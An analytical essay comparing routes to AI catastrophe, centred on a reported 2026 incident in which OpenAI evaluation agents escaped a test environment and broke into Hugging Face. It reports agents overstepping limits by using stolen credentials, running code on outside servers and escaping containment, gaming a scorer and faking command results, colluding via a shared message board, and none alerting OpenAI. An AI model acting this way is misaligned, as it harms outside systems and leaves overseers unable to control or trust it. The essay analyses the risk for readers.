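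| Argument | Malicious person needed? | Explosion or superintelligence needed? | Sudden harm? | Evidence so far | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity, as an intelligence explosion | No | Explosion, usually leading to superintelligence | Yes | AI does a growing share of AI research, but may not sustain an explosion | Slower development, inspection, alignment |
| Deliberate release | Usually, though some people may only want to free an AI | No | Probably | Crude attempts such as ChaosGPT, and strong hacking skills in tests | Secure model weights, fewer dangerous skills in open models, strong defences |
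| Misalignment without malice | No | Very capable AI for the worst outcomes, but no explosion | Possibly | Experiments and the Hugging Face incident | Alignment, monitoring, a reliable way to stop the system |
| Misuse | Yes | No | Usually | Real computer attacks, but no known pandemic | Safeguards, policing, repaired software, vaccines |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | Reasoning and historical comparison | Institutions that preserve people's influence |
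| AI-assisted seizure of power | Yes, but an ambitious one | Neither, though a large lead in AI helps | Often | Many past coups, none known to have depended on AI | Checks for secret loyalties, shared access |

Only the singularity scenario depends on an intelligence explosion, so a proof that none will happen would not refute the other five arguments. It would weaken some of them, because an explosion could produce the highly capable AI that the misalignment argument requires or give a plotter the lead they want. If nobody wanted to destroy humanity, deliberate release would become much less likely, but misalignment and gradual disempowerment would be as likely as before.

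### The Hugging Face incident

Two events show that whether an AI was told to do harm is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. In 2023 someone told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, but it only ran a few searches and wrote a few posts. In July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to do harm.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) is OpenAI's own account of the incident. The company was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and bring back a hidden code, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI had given the agents no internet access, meant them to work alone, and reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do. Most of the trouble came from an unusually persistent, unreleased research model.

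Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck could still reach a shared service for installing software, and they began leaving messages for each other there. Using what they learned from each other, agents exploited flaws in the service to get online, then found publicly exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys. They then ran their own programs on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

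In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded from the text the agents wrote while reasoning that their main motive for the break-in was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. OpenAI's first statement, OpenAI (2026), described the models in July as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, but the investigators found that by then the agents had long known how to produce the flags. The agents had read that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

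Reports of the number of agents differ because they count different groups. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) wrote that "thousands" had collaborated, while Stan reported that about 1,200 had reached the internet. Wijk and colleagues, who had the message records, give the most reliable figures:

- OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.
- About 1,200 of them used the main message board.
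- About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The 1,200 is therefore not the number that OpenAI tested or the number that got online. The figure of 70,000 in some reports refers to messages and files.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Some refused, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". Another paused because it had no permission to harm real systems, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), a handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

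People also missed their chances. An OpenAI team had noticed messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand what was happening. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

### Doubts about the story

Some critics suspected a publicity stunt. The computer scientist John Thickstun told ABC News that when OpenAI describes its models as dangerous, investors hear that they are powerful (*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) points to a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release and later received a billion dollars from Microsoft.

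OpenAI did not invent the break-in, though it may well have enjoyed the attention. Hugging Face had reported an attack by an autonomous AI system before it knew where the attack came from. OpenAI also later admitted that its staff had missed warnings in May, which reflects badly on the company.

The security expert Marcus Hutchins made a better criticism in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, calling OpenAI "completely reckless" for weakening the safeguards, building a leaky test environment and monitoring it too loosely. In the same article, the researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected that talk of an AI "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model.

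OpenAI's own figures support Hutchins. In a test the company designed afterwards, adding the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI also had no system monitoring the agents' written reasoning during this evaluation. The monitoring system it was using by late August, after studying the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. An insecure environment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

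The outside investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential details. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, and they had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* thought the terms were far too restrictive and wanted the access that air-crash investigators have. That would be an improvement, particularly for judging how OpenAI missed the warnings, a question the investigators had agreed not to examine.

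### What intent adds to the risk

ChaosGPT and the OpenAI agents differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of their goals. Three years of progress separate them, and OpenAI had asked its agents to act as hackers, though only against test targets. A proper test would give the same model a harmless goal in one run and a murderous goal in another, then compare what it did. Still, the two cases show that a harmful instruction is neither necessary nor sufficient to make an AI dangerous.

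The OpenAI agents did not need malice to adopt a criminal's methods either. They used other people's passwords, recruited helpers and falsified records. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But a method of falsifying records works regardless of the motive, as Bostrom's argument predicts.

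The incident only partly fits that argument. Some agents gathered passwords and access they had no immediate use for, which looks like instrumental convergence. But others agreed to wreck their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer behaved. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or had already spoiled their chances of passing. Bostrom could explain why such an agent would not cling to survival, since survival is useful only as a means to a goal. But he assumes that an AI will protect its goal, and these agents readily adopted other agents' goals.

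Under a malicious person's direction, the agents would have used their access differently. The agents were trying to get a pass mark, and damaging Hugging Face would not have helped. One agent declined to delete or restart the company's systems because of "huge ethical risks". Someone who wanted destruction would have told the agents to delete everything, and would probably have chosen a hospital or a power company instead. They would also have kept going after the first success, whereas an agent that was sure of passing would have had no reason to continue.

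Intent matters again once people discover the attack. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, locked away the model and told Hugging Face what had happened. Someone who had released the agents on purpose would have hidden them and rented more servers. Two American lawmakers proposed a law in July under which companies that build the strongest AI systems would have to retain some means of slowing, suspending or shutting them down. That would help a company that wants to regain control after an accident, but it would do little about a copy running on a stranger's computer.

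A harmful instruction makes an AI easier to stop in one respect. Safeguards can catch a request such as "destroy humanity" unless the attacker disguises it, whereas "pass this test" contains nothing harmful for them to detect.

An AI attack tends to be worse when a person intends it, but accidents are probably much more common, because companies run enormous numbers of agents every day and few people want to cause a catastrophe.

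### How the boundary has moved

For decades, a few mathematicians and futurists discussed the intelligence explosion. Now leading researchers advise governments on it. Hinton and Bengio's co-authors on the September paper include Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Chan and colleagues propose a speed limit on the growth of AI's abilities, running automated research on networks with no outside connection, and emergency plans for a loss of control.

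The idea is now taken seriously but remains unsettled. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate or level off. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from 30 November 2026, explains that people still set the research priorities and that progress could slow down or speed up.

Deliberate release has not gained the same prominence. OpenAI's account of the incident ends with a short warning that others may use similar abilities "deliberately to carry out attacks". Developers and governments mostly treat deliberate release as a type of misuse.

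That makes sense before a release, because the same filters and police work can stop both a blackmailer and someone who wants to kill everyone. After a release, an arrest may no longer help. Someone must find the running copies and shut them down, using the emergency plans that Chan and colleagues want for accidents.

The two scenarios could also combine. The AI Security Institute warns that automated research could bring forward the abilities needed for cyber or biological attacks. If open-weight models kept up with the most advanced ones, an intelligence explosion inside a careful company could soon give those abilities to people who take no precautions.

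### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such an explosion is coming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that might outwit its makers. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

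Their main argument is that AI takes time to spread, because a new method has to become a useful product and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Better models do not remove these delays, especially in hospitals and other places where mistakes can do serious harm.

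In a comment on Anthropic's figures for automated research, Narayanan applies similar reasoning to AI companies. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, and the benefit to users is unclear. Research may go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the hard-to-define work between tasks. Individual scientists can also become more productive while their field slows down, particularly if everyone relies on similar models and has similar ideas.

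Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is good for safety because it gives people regular chances to oversee the process. He worries about a closed loop in which AI improves itself without human involvement, and considers that loop a better target for regulation than computing power. His view is close to that of Chan and colleagues on this point, although he thinks an intelligence explosion is much less likely than they do.

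Because nobody can be sure which view is right, the original essay recommends resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage whatever goes wrong, such as better computer security, early warning of epidemics and keeping power widely distributed. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, such restrictions would make people less safe, for instance by leaving a few companies in control of it.

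The defence of Hugging Face supports part of this. Its security staff needed AI to analyse the attack, but the safeguards on leading commercial models hindered this, so they used a Chinese model they could run themselves. Rules keeping such models off the market would have hurt the victim. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) don't dismiss the episode, and they mention others, including one in which OpenAI agents attacked a software library and tried to upload malicious programs. They look for a middle ground between security experts and AI safety researchers, many of whom see these events as a crisis of alignment.

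*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal, since a technology can spread slowly for years and still end up unlike anything before it. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It also accepts that some of their policies may be correct, but for the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that defenders cannot safely slow down while their adversaries speed up.

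The objection is sound, but it does not show that an explosion will happen. The Hugging Face incident suggests another weakness in the argument from slow adoption, which is that slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more reliably than it delays attacks. A hospital may take ten years to adopt AI, but an AI agent can attack the hospital's computers before then.

Resilience helps against most of the dangers in the table, including deliberate release, and no one has to predict which will come first. Resilience works by letting people survive a failure and learn from it. Hugging Face could repair its servers and change its passwords, but people might not get a second chance against a misaligned superintelligence or a sufficiently deadly virus.
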